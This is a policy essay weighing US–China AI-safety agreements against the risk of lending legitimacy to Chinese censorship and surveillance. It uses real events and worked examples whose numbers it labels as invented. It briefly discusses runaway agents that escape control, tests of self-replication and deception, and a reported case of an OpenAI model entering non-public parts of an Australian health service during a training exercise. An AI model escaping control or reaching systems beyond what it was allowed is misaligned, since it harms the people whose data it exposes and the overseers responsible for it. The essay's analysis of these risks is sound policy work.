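The case for signing rests mostly on frontier risk, the danger of very large harm from the most capable AI systems, such as loss of human control or help with mass-casualty weapons. A text deserves credit if it caused governments to reduce that danger or made it easier for them to do so, but much less if it only recorded what they were already doing. Influence is as hard to separate from coincidence in the governments' texts as in the scientists' statements.

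### Bletchley and the scientific report

The most solid result of the Bletchley summit is the International AI Safety Report, a survey of the evidence on what advanced AI can do and how it might cause harm. The countries at the summit agreed to support the report, which Yoshua Bengio leads with advice from a panel of government nominees. His team published an interim version in May 2024, a full report in January 2025 and a second full report in February 2026. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences was China's nominee to the panel for the first full report.

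Chinese and Western officials therefore share an account of the evidence, even on subjects as sensitive as AI-assisted bioweapons. The report's effect on policy is harder to find. A government can nominate an expert and then ignore the result, and the report is designed to make no policy recommendations. Support has also shifted. China backed the 2026 edition and the United States declined to, which few people would have predicted in 2023.

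The declaration probably helped the scientific report, but Britain could have commissioned Bengio without it. The signatories made a general promise to support international research on frontier AI safety, and Britain announced the report separately. Britain would have had more trouble getting a Chinese nominee if it had excluded China from the summit, so the invitation may have mattered more than the declaration's text.

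China's behavior after Bletchley suggests that the declaration committed it to little. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, Chinese officials attended the ministers' session but did not join the ministerial statement, in which 27 countries and the EU agreed to work on thresholds for severe AI risks. One Chinese company, Zhipu, was among the first 16 developers that promised in Seoul to publish safety frameworks for their most capable models. It doesn't seem to have published one by the deadline, the Paris summit of February 2025.

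Some of the gaps in China's record exist because other governments chose to leave it out. On the second day of the Bletchley summit, Britain and a smaller group of allies reached an agreement on testing new models before release, which did not include China. China was also not in the international network of AI safety institutes that the United States and nine other members launched in November 2024. It did join the Paris and New Delhi texts, but those were broader and dealt less with catastrophic danger.

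### Human control of nuclear weapons

At a meeting in Lima on November 16, 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The White House and the Chinese government each reported the agreement in their own account of the meeting. The two leaders did not sign a common document, though people usually call the agreement a joint statement.

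This is the best example of a text with China that added something new on a grave danger. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar commitment in 2022, and in 2024 American officials publicly asked China and Russia to match it. The sentence restated existing American policy, but China had not made this promise publicly before Lima, and the summit probably led it to do so.

There is much less reason to think the promise changed what either military does. Neither government was known to be planning to let AI launch nuclear weapons. China's leaders already had reason to keep launch decisions to themselves, since the Party closely guards its control of the armed forces. Nobody can inspect the two governments' command systems to check whether they comply.

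The promise is also narrow. If an AI system misread satellite data and reported 40 incoming missiles, a president with ten minutes to decide might believe it and order a launch. Neither government would have broken its promise, because a human made the decision, but the AI system's error would effectively have caused the launch.

Two months earlier, China had declined to endorse a broader version of the same idea, the blueprint on military AI from that September's conference in Seoul. The blueprint called for human control over the actions that inform a nuclear decision as well as those that carry it out, which would have covered the misread satellite data. China may have objected to the broader scope, or it may have preferred to make its promise to the United States rather than in a text that others had drafted. Either way, China made a commitment in a two-country format that it had not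 made at a conference of dozens of countries.

The talks around the nuclear promise did not last. The first round of the Geneva dialogue on AI, in May 2024, went badly. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, recalls that the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese sent foreign policy specialists who wanted the United States to lift export controls. The planned second round was never put on the agenda after Trump took office, according to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026).

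### From guardrails to an incident channel

Trump and Xi discussed AI at all three of their meetings between May and November 2026. Each time, their governments made a new promise before showing any result from the previous one.

After the Beijing summit in May, Trump said that he and Xi had discussed possibly working together on guardrails. Treasury Secretary Bessent was more definite, telling CNBC, according to Fudan University, that the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices so that "non-state actors don't get a hold of these models". He also wanted to put American values into AI and spread them around the world. On May 19 China's foreign ministry confirmed only that the two governments would start a dialogue. Neither government seems to have published a protocol since.

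The dialogue began on September 20 in New York, during trade talks. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), a Xinhua report, covers it in one sentence at the end. Bessent again gave more detail than Beijing did. He said the two countries had agreed on a formal channel that would include an emergency hotline, and that they aimed for a common view of major risks such as runaway agents, AI systems that act on their own and escape control (星島日報's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026)).

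A few days later, according to the Chinese account in *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026), Xi told Trump at the White House that the two countries could continue the dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI. The governments then announced the channel for AI incidents in their parallel statements. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) found no major breakthroughs at the summit, though analysts thought the new working groups could help stop disputes from escalating.

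Unlike the nuclear promise, the channel needs both governments to take part, so an agreement between them would directly cause it. It is unclear whether the channel exists yet. The Greek news site InfoCom noted that the White House gave no start date. On November 10 Bessent described plans for a direct way to report serious incidents, but he did not say whether anyone could use it (VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026)).

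In the same speech, Bessent said he expected the two countries to use the next round to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep "human judgment firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). These would be useful subjects. Singer had recommended in May that the talks start with methods for testing extreme risks, including "red teams", groups that deliberately try to make a model misbehave. But Beijing's public summary of the September agreement listed none of Bessent's topics.

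It isn't clear whether the White House's promise of another exchange by November was kept as planned. The Korea Times took the promise to mean the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen, where Trump and Xi discussed AI on November 19. On a generous reading, that discussion would be enough. But the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 reported that the two governments had confirmed a separate session for November 27. Neither government appears to have announced a result from that session by November 28, so the November exchange has no known results yet beyond what the presidents agreed.

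### What the presidents agreed in Shenzhen

The new understanding on military AI comes from Bessent, who described it in two different ways in one sentence quoted by The Straits Times. He said first that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions".

These are very different rules. Some warships carry guns that can detect and shoot down an incoming missile without waiting for an order, because a sailor would react too slowly. A rule about *any* decision would forbid this, while a rule about *major* actions would allow it and would probably also let a small drone choose its own target. The rule about major actions would forbid almost nothing that armies do today, since no government launches an invasion without a human ordering it.

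Later in the same interview, Bessent explained that no major operation should start without a human, which supports the weaker reading. If that is what the presidents meant, they mostly recorded current practice, though it could still be useful as a limit on what the two militaries build next. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's army wants AI to speed up its decisions so that it can act before its enemies do. He warned that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on AI recommendations. Neither version of Bessent's rule covers that kind of reliance, which is also the problem in the satellite example.

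Chinese state media did not confirm the military understanding in their account of the meeting. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports only that Xi wanted the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that the technology always remains under human control. Beijing may well agree with Bessent's version, since it fits Xi's words. But an American diplomat who wanted to hold China to it would have no Chinese text to quote. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither government has explained how the understanding will work.

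Trump's "joint guardrails" are even vaguer. He announced them in Washington on November 20, saying of super intelligence that "it may be too super". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), an NPR report, adds that nobody has said what the guardrails would contain, when officials would negotiate them or how they would apply to the two countries. A day earlier, Trump had warned in Shenzhen that regulation could hold back innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). So far, the announcement shows only that he is willing to be seen agreeing with Xi on AI safety.

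### Did foreign dialogue change China's own safety work?

The most encouraging changes have happened inside China, where officials and researchers now do much more about frontier risk than in 2023. If joint texts had caused this, it would be a real achievement, because Chinese rules and tests cover models that Western governments can't regulate.

The first version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, from September 2024, warned that AI might one day copy itself, seek power and compete with humans for control, and that it might help non-experts make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. The 2025 and 2026 versions gave these dangers more attention. The framework is only guidance, so a company can ignore its passages on self-improving models without breaking the law, but it cannot launch a chatbot without running the political refusal tests.

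The China AI Safety and Development Association is more a network of leading universities and laboratories than a new agency, and it has no power to stop a company from releasing a model. Carnegie researchers who studied its origins say its main job at first was to represent China in international discussions.

Researchers at the Shanghai AI Laboratory have done the most technical work. In July 2025 they published tests of Chinese and foreign models in seven areas, including cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, self-replication and deception. For each area they set a yellow line as an early warning and a red line for intolerable danger. No model crossed a red line. Most stayed below the yellow line on self-replication, but the researchers couldn't rule out that most had crossed it on biological and chemical risks. Singer reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of the American company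 Anthropic, found the laboratory's results similar to his own company's, which matters because the two groups have little reason to flatter each other.

Some evidence suggests that foreign contact helped. The Chinese association resembles the safety institutes that Britain and the United States set up around the Bletchley summit, and it presented itself to the world at the time of the Paris summit. It is hard to see why China would have wanted such a body if other countries had not had them. The Shanghai laboratory's "red lines" and "early warning" thresholds also resemble the scientists' statements from Beijing and Venice, and the laboratory hosted one of those meetings in the month it published its tests.

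The evidence against giving joint texts much credit is stronger. Chinese officials were already talking this way before Bletchley. In 2021, the expert committee of China's science ministry published ethical norms that called for keeping AI under human control at all times, nearly the same words Xi used with Trump five years later. MIRI documents that in July 2023, more than three months before the summit, China's UN ambassador compared AI to a "runaway wild horse" and told the Security Council that people must be able to press the stop button.

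Official talks with Washington also don't explain the timing of the later work well. The association, the second framework and the Shanghai tests all appeared in 2025, when the American and Chinese governments were not holding their AI dialogue. If the talks had been the main cause, progress should have slowed when they stopped.

A simpler explanation is that Chinese companies began building more capable models in those years. Singer expects these models to soon match American ones that have found software flaws experts had missed for decades. A government with such a model has reason to worry about the security of its own banks and power stations, regardless of what it signed at Bletchley. China could also draw on foreign research, because American companies publish many of their safety tests.

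The summits may still have played a smaller role. They may have given Chinese scientists an argument to use with officials, as the Carnegie researchers believe, or made the work respectable a year or two earlier. That would be a meaningful contribution, but it would come from China's participation and would not require a substantial joint text.

### What is still missing

No AI text with China includes a way to check whether the signatories comply. This is partly a technical problem. A satellite can photograph a missile silo, but a dangerous model looks like any other file, and a data center training it looks like one running a video recommendation system. The Venice signatories wanted research into verification, but governments have not announced a joint program. Until someone solves the problem, each government has to trust the other's promises.

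EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that the two governments have not defined "incident" for the incident channel, or said publicly who would staff it or what happens after an alert. The article also reports that in June 2026 an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service during a training exercise. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. Without a definition of "incident", nobody outside the two governments could say whether Washington should have told Beijing.

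If the service had been Chinese, officials in Beijing would have seen an American system inside a government network and had to decide quickly whether it was an accident or an attack. Christopher LaRoche described this danger in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, EconoTimes reports. He argued that the two countries lack common criteria for when to send a warning and a common understanding of how to respond to one.

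The 1971 US-Soviet agreement on preventing accidental war was more specific. Each side promised to notify the other at once of any unexplained incident involving a possible nuclear detonation, or if its missile warning systems detected unidentified objects. An officer could tell from those clauses when to notify the other side. They left room for judgment, but far less than the single word "incident" does.

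Even a well-designed channel fails if one side doesn't answer. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart, although the two militaries had had a direct telephone link for about 15 years. The AI channel could fail the same way in the first serious crisis, when Beijing might prefer silence to admitting a fault in a Chinese model.

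China's record on military AI has also worsened since 2023. It supported a general call for responsible military use at a conference in The Hague in February 2023, but did not join the more specific texts of 2024 and 2026. The United States joined the 2024 text but not the 2026 one. The Shenzhen understanding might partly make up for this, but it would need a written version that both governments accept.

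Finally, neither government wants to slow AI development. In September Trump was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve US leadership, according to The Straits Times, and in Shenzhen he rejected "any form of globalist regulation" (VOA). Chinese leaders sound more cautious. Xi asks for AI under human control, and Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang warned in January 2025 that reckless competition between countries could turn into a "gray rhino", an obvious danger that everyone ignores. Yet in August 2025 Beijing published a plan to spread AI through the economy, with a target of over 90% use of AI agents and smart devices by 2030.

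The race over chips has continued too. On November 16, three days before the presidents met, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese access to advanced chips in overseas data centers. None of the joint texts promised a pause or an end to export controls, so it would be unfair to call this a failure of those texts. But if the speed of the race is the main danger, the texts have not yet reduced it.

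The choice of negotiators could make the chip dispute a bigger obstacle. Vice Premier He Lifeng and Bessent lead both the trade talks and the AI dialogue, so either side could easily use one as leverage in the other. Singer argues that Washington should reject any deal that trades chips for safety promises. That seems right as long as nobody can verify the promises, because the United States couldn't get the chips back.

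### Which gains needed a joint text?

The governments could have achieved most of the gains so far without a joint text, through private channels, parallel statements or changes to their own rules.

| Gain | What it required | Was a common text necessary? | Possible substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report with Chinese participation | Funding, scientists and a Chinese nominee | No | An invitation from the host |
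| UN scientific panel on AI | A decision of the General Assembly | Yes | None inside the UN |
| Promise on nuclear weapons | A public commitment from each president | No | Parallel statements, which the governments used |
| Channel for AI incidents | Agreed contacts, thresholds and procedures | Yes, but it could stay confidential | None, since one government can't run it alone |
| Understanding on military AI | A clear rule that both armed forces accept | Probably, to settle what "major" means | National rules for each military |
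| Risk evaluations in China | Technical knowledge and official support | No | Published research, scientists' meetings and Chinese rules |

The UN's scientific panel on AI is the clearest case for a common text. The General Assembly created it by consensus in August 2025, so China and the Western democracies had to accept the same wording. Its 40 scientists are to report every year on AI's risks and opportunities. No private meeting could have given the panel the authority that comes from such agreement. But the panel is too new to have proved its worth, and its mandate is so broad that frontier risk may get little attention. The United States voted against the list of members in February 2026.

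Biden could have made the nuclear promise alone, and in effect already had. Xi could also have announced the policy in a speech at any time, but he had not done so despite American requests. He probably wanted to make the promise next to an American president, as an equal, and to get the same promise back. The promise mattered because both governments made it at the same moment and in nearly the same words, which they did without negotiating a communiqué.

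Private channels could have replaced much of the rest. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggests starting with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, according to EconoTimes. A method for testing whether a model can help someone grow a virus is useful to engineers even if their presidents have signed nothing. However, Chinese researchers at state laboratories may need political cover before they can talk to Americans about this work, and a public agreement between leaders can provide it. Such cover may turn out to be the main benefit of the May agreement to hold a dialogue, but nobody has yet shown that the agreement led to any technical exchange.

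Unilateral rules can do more than governments or their critics tend to suggest. China can require its developers to test for bioweapons risks through the same filing system it uses for political content. The United States can order its armed forces to keep people in charge of lethal decisions. Neither rule would depend on trusting the other country. But each government may hesitate to accept a burden that its rival avoids. A shared promise could help with this if the two governments had some way to check it.

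The incident channel can't work without an agreed document, because both governments have to know whom to call, what to report and how quickly to reply. Washington and Moscow settled the practical details of their 1963 hotline in a short memorandum, with an annex on cables, radio links and teleprinters. American and Chinese officials would need something similar for AI, plus a list of the events that trigger a call. They could write it without mentioning values or governance, and they wouldn't have to publish it.

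## When would the gains outweigh the cost?

A joint text is worth signing if the good it adds exceeds the harm it adds. Written out, the condition is:

(added chance of getting a safety measure) × (value of that measure) > the sum, over all audiences, of (added acceptance of repressive rules) × (harm that acceptance does)

The most important thing is to count only the gains and harms that the declaration adds. If Washington and Beijing would have set up a warning channel anyway, the declaration deserves no credit for it. Critics also can't blame it for the whole spread of Chinese AI rules, most of which has other causes. Wong and Fedasiuk, who count more than $22 billion in Chinese digital projects across 106 countries since 2017, think the rules spread mainly because Chinese companies bundle them with infrastructure.

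A joint declaration probably adds most when each government wants a measure but won't adopt it alone. On September 8, 2026, Treasury Secretary Bessent said the United States couldn't pause AI development because the Chinese wouldn't. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, a center-left think tank in Washington, notes that Chinese cooperation might or might not change his mind.

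### Two texts with invented numbers

All the numbers in this example are invented to show how the comparison works. 100 points is the harm done when one more country copies China's chatbot rules.

The narrow text sets up a channel for warning of AI incidents. Suppose a working channel is worth 1,000 points, as much as keeping ten countries from copying the rules, and the chance of getting one is 30% with the text and 10% without it, because officials can still phone each other. In mid-November the two governments were still relying largely on direct contact between senior officials, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). The gain from the narrow text is then (0.30 − 0.10) × 1,000 = 200 points.

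The broad text is a declaration on AI for development. Its safety measure, worth 400 points, is basic testing of the AI systems that hospitals and public services in poorer countries use. The declaration raises the chance of such testing only from 20% to 25%, because health ministries have their own reasons to want it. The gain is 0.05 × 400 = 20 points.

To estimate the costs, suppose 30 countries would copy China's rules if every official in third countries accepted them. That would do 3,000 points of harm, or 30 points for each percent of officials who accept the rules. The broad declaration raises acceptance more than the narrow text does because it covers more of the subjects in China's rules.

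| Audience | Harm per percentage point | Narrow: added acceptance | Narrow: cost | Broad: added acceptance | Broad: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officials in third countries | 30 | 0.2 | 6 | 1.0 | 30 |
| People in China | 10 | 0.2 | 2 | 0.5 | 5 |
| Delegates to UN and standards bodies | 10 | 0.1 | 1 | 1.0 | 10 |
| Public in the signing democracies | 5 | 0.2 | 1 | 1.0 | 5 |
| Total | | | 10 | | 50 |

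The narrow text gains 200 points at a cost of 10, while the broad declaration gains 20 at a cost of 50. To break even, each must raise the chance of its measure by the cost divided by the measure's value. The narrow text must therefore raise the chance of a working channel by 1 percentage point (10 / 1,000), and the broad declaration must raise the chance of testing by 12.5 percentage points (50 / 400), from 20% to 32.5%.

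The next table changes one input at a time and shows the gain minus the cost.

| Input | Range | Narrow text | Broad declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the original numbers) | | +190 | −30 |
| Added chance of the measure | 0 to 40 points (narrow); 0 to 15 points (broad) | −10 to +390 | −50 to +10 |
| Value of the measure | Half to double | +90 to +390 | −40 to −10 |
| Added acceptance among third-country officials | 0 to 3 points | +196 to +106 | 0 to −90 |

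For the narrow text, the result depends most on the added chance, the only input here that can turn the gain into a loss. For the broad declaration, it depends most on how third-country officials react. The ranges are invented, like the other inputs, but they suggest what to investigate. A government considering a narrow text should ask its negotiators what they could get without one. Before signing a broad declaration, it would learn more from studying how foreign officials react, which nobody has measured.

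The answer also depends on the alternative. If a confidential exchange of contacts and procedures gave the channel a 29% chance, a public text would only break even. A broad declaration might also bring poorer countries training or computing power. An extra benefit worth 30 points would be enough to justify the declaration, counting only help that those countries would not have received without it.

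### Rights that governments may not trade

Many people would reject this trade-off regardless of the numbers, because they think a government may not accept the persecution of some people to make others safer.

The Israeli philosopher Avishai Margalit (2009) defends a limited version of this view in *On Compromise and Rotten Compromises*. He approves of most political compromises, especially for the sake of peace, but says governments must avoid "rotten" ones "come what may". A rotten compromise is an agreement to establish or maintain an inhuman regime, meaning one that combines cruelty with humiliation. He argues that such a regime attacks the basis of morality, which is treating humans as humans. If he is right, no benefit could make up for helping to maintain one.

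One of his examples, the Munich Agreement of 1938, was rotten because Hitler was a party to it, and a pact with him was a pact with radical evil. With the US Constitution, the problem was the terms, including a clause that required free states to return people who had escaped from slavery.

An incident channel easily passes a test based on content, because it does nothing to keep Uyghurs detained. The UN cybercrime convention does worse because, like the clause on escaped slaves, it could lead one government to help another catch someone who had done nothing wrong.

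A test based on who the partner is would be harder to apply. China's treatment of the Uyghurs is a strong reason to call its government inhuman in Margalit's sense. But he uses the word sparingly, and in 2009 he declined to apply it to clerical rule in Iran. He also distinguishes between inhuman regimes. According to a review in Commonweal, he considers compromise with Stalin's Soviet Union more acceptable than compromise with Nazi Germany.

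Asked about deals with inhuman regimes that have nuclear weapons, Margalit said such deals might be permissible if the weapons amounted to coercion, but not otherwise. That exception may not cover AI declarations with China, because the danger of a Chinese laboratory losing control of a model isn't a threat that Beijing is making.

The best reply is to accept Margalit's prohibition but apply it only to texts that help someone carry out repression. A government would reject any such text, whatever it offered in return, and then compare the gains and costs of the others. Margalit would still see a cost in agreeing to those other texts, since he thinks compromise confers legitimacy on the other side's point of view.

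### How much complicity is too much?

Lepora and Goodin (2013), in *On Complicity and Compromise*, are more willing to weigh the wrong of complicity against the good it achieves. Chiara Lepora worked as a doctor for Médecins Sans Frontières, and the book starts with a young soldier in a war-torn country asking her whether he should use condoms when committing rape. She said yes, and afterward wondered whether her answer had made her complicit in any rape he went on to commit. She and the philosopher Robert Goodin conclude that complicity is wrong in itself but can still be the right choice if it is the only way to achieve a greater good.

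They treat complicity as a matter of degree and even give a formula for blame, which Reagle, in *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, sets out:

blame = (responsibility × badness of the wrong × contribution to it) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

On an invented scale from 0 to 1, a democracy that signs an incident-warning text might score 1 for responsibility, because it acts freely and knows about Xinjiang. The wrong might score 0.9, its contribution 0.001 and shared purpose 0, so the blame is 0.0009. A country that sold cameras to the police in Xinjiang might score 0.2 for contribution, which makes the blame 0.18, or 200 times as much. The formula measures only blame, so a government still has to show that the good it achieves justifies that blame.

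A review of *On Complicity and Compromise* in *Ethics & International Affairs* acknowledges that some readers may find this approach too permissive. The philosopher Christopher Kutz's view supports that objection. Levine explains in *Christopher Kutz on Complicity* that Kutz thinks people who take part in a group that does wrong are answerable for it whether or not they affect the outcome. If he is right, counting only what a signature adds is a mistake, and a democracy couldn't excuse itself by pointing out that Beijing would censor chatbots anyway.

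The answer depends on what the signatories are doing together. Governments that sign a warning text are acting together to warn each other, which doesn't involve censorship. But if they jointly promise to fight "harmful information", they share some responsibility for what each of them does in the name of that promise. Kutz's view is therefore a good reason to refuse such a clause even if it would change nothing.

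Kutz also holds that participants owe an account of what they did, but owing one doesn't mean they should never have taken part. Lepora and Goodin similarly want people to recognize early that they have "a case to answer". A minister could do this by telling parliament, before signing, what the declaration is expected to achieve and which Chinese practices it does not excuse.

### When the stakes are extinction

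People who fear human extinction may think the comparison gives too much weight to legitimizing censorship and surveillance. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Tech insiders are building bunkers* urges Trump and Xi to make a strong agreement because competition raises the chance of losing control of AI. The MIRI memo collects Chinese statements that might be openings for such an agreement.

Neither explicitly argues that the stakes outweigh any harm to rights, but that conclusion is easy to reach. If preventing extinction is worth 100 million points, a declaration that raises the chance of preventing it by one in a million is worth 100 points. That is twice the cost of the broad declaration, and by this reasoning almost any text is worth signing.

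But nobody can tell whether such a small effect is positive or negative. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and then secretly built one of the largest biological weapons programs in history. R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* points out that countries that kept their promises did not anticipate this. An AI declaration could give false reassurance in the same way. If the declaration raised the chance of extinction by one in a million, the loss would be 100 points, on top of any harm to rights.

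High stakes are therefore a good reason to sign texts with traceable effects, such as an agreed procedure for reporting a runaway AI system, but not to sign everything. High stakes could even be a reason against negotiating a broad declaration, since the officials involved could be working on the procedure instead.

### Who pays and who decides?

Uyghurs and censored users would suffer much of the harm, but they have no say in the decision and no representatives at the negotiations. *The Party's AI* (2025), from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, describes how the Chinese Communist Party uses language models to suppress dissent before it happens.

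Wang makes this objection most clearly in her Lawfare article. In November 2023, police in Shanghai questioned a man who had gone to a Halloween parade dressed as a surveillance camera, and the public never learned what happened to him. Subtracting his losses from other people's gains can leave a positive total even though he gets nothing.

American politicians can make this worse without meaning to. Senator James Lankford, an Oklahoma Republican who supports the dialogue, told Semafor that both countries would have "threats on their culture". He may not have meant much by it, but the officials who would define a threat to Chinese culture in those talks work for the government that is suppressing Uyghur culture.

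The strongest reply is that Uyghurs and censored users would also suffer in an engineered pandemic or a war that began with a misread AI alert. A government that refuses to sign is also deciding for them. It can also give their losses extra weight. If harm to people in China and to third countries counts triple in the example, the narrow text's total harm is 26 points, still far below its gain of 200. The broad declaration's harm rises to 120 points, which makes it look even worse.

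This only partly answers Wang, because the people affected haven't consented to a weight chosen in Washington. Nobody can hold a free vote in Xinjiang, but governments can consult Uyghur organizations in exile and Chinese dissidents before they negotiate.

### Four policies and their defenders

Few of the people who argued about AI cooperation with China in 2025 and 2026 based their position on how much it would legitimize censorship and surveillance, but their proposals fall roughly into four policies.

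The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, wants the United States to talk to China without making formal agreements, because it expects cheating. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited how many battleships each country could build, and ships are easier to count than AI capability. When Japan withdrew in 1934, the other members had spent years planning their navies around limits that Japan no longer accepted.

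This is a good argument against binding limits on AI development, but it doesn't apply to a warning channel, which wouldn't limit development. R Street favors crisis channels and praises the Cold War hotline, which was set up under a signed memorandum. A reliable way to verify compliance would remove most of R Street's objection. Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, is wary even of talks because he expects China to use them to steal intellectual property. A few years of talks without such theft might reassure him.

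A democracy that refuses to sign with Beijing can still sign with other authoritarian governments. In November 2026 the United States and nine partners signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains, and VOA lists Qatar and the United Arab Emirates among the signatories.

**Governments should sign only narrow texts on frontier risk.** The Center for American Progress asked for a joint presidential statement on loss of control, an "AI red phone" and a shared definition of a "genuine security threat". It acknowledges repression and calls China the top exporter of surveillance equipment, but argues that the Party would cooperate to protect its own rule, which a rogue AI could threaten. The definition matters a great deal because that phrase comes from a post by the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV, and *anquan* (safety or security) can cover so much.

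Others want narrow agreements on different subjects. CNAS (2026), a Washington defense think tank, favors measures to prevent accidents with military AI, and a ChinaFile contributor suggests an agreement on screening synthetic DNA. Supporters of this policy should reconsider if Beijing ignores the channel during a serious incident or Chinese regulators start citing the text to defend their refusal tests.

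**Signing broadly with reservations** is more often practiced than defended. European governments routinely join broad UN texts and put their objections on record. Wong and Fedasiuk come closest to defending the policy. They want Washington to join multilateral AI frameworks and shape them, although they don't discuss reservations. Their main concern is competition. If other countries adopt Chinese-style rules, an American company must build a separate censored model, censor its answers in some other way, or leave the market. Google censored its search results in China from 2006 and withdrew in 2010.

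If they are right, a democracy's participation could make Chinese-style rules *less* accepted than if Beijing wrote the text without it. Suppose the broad declaration lowered acceptance among third-country officials by 1 point instead of raising it. The total cost would fall from 50 to −10, and the declaration's gains would exceed its cost by 30 points. Their case would be much weaker if Chinese-style clauses spread just as fast after American negotiators helped write the texts.

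**The US and China could cooperate without joint texts.** In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) proposes "AI safety in parallel", in which each country reduces risks for its own reasons and the two exchange warnings and methods for testing dangerous models. He would share a technique even with an adversary if it made a model 25% safer and 2% more capable. He would walk away if Chinese officials only wanted to trade safety promises for chips. In *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*, MacCarthy (2026) also wants to start by sharing information, with no expectation of an agreement. Later, each country could require models, including Chinese models that anyone can download, to pass safety tests before release.

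Avoiding joint declarations doesn't entirely prevent legitimization. Sheehan writes that China regulated AI extensively without dramatically slowing innovation, and that Americans can learn from parts of its system. He also says many parts conflict with American values on free speech, but a Chinese editor could quote the praise and omit the criticism.

Even so, this approach is probably the best default of the four, because it can deliver many of the same gains and gives Beijing less to quote. It works worst where both governments have to follow the same procedure, as with incident warnings. In those cases, the gains from a narrow text outweigh its small downside. Sheehan treats binding agreements as a bonus and accepts that his approach may prove insufficient. If the two governments misread an AI incident because they had never agreed what to report, that would be strong evidence that the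 approach was insufficient.
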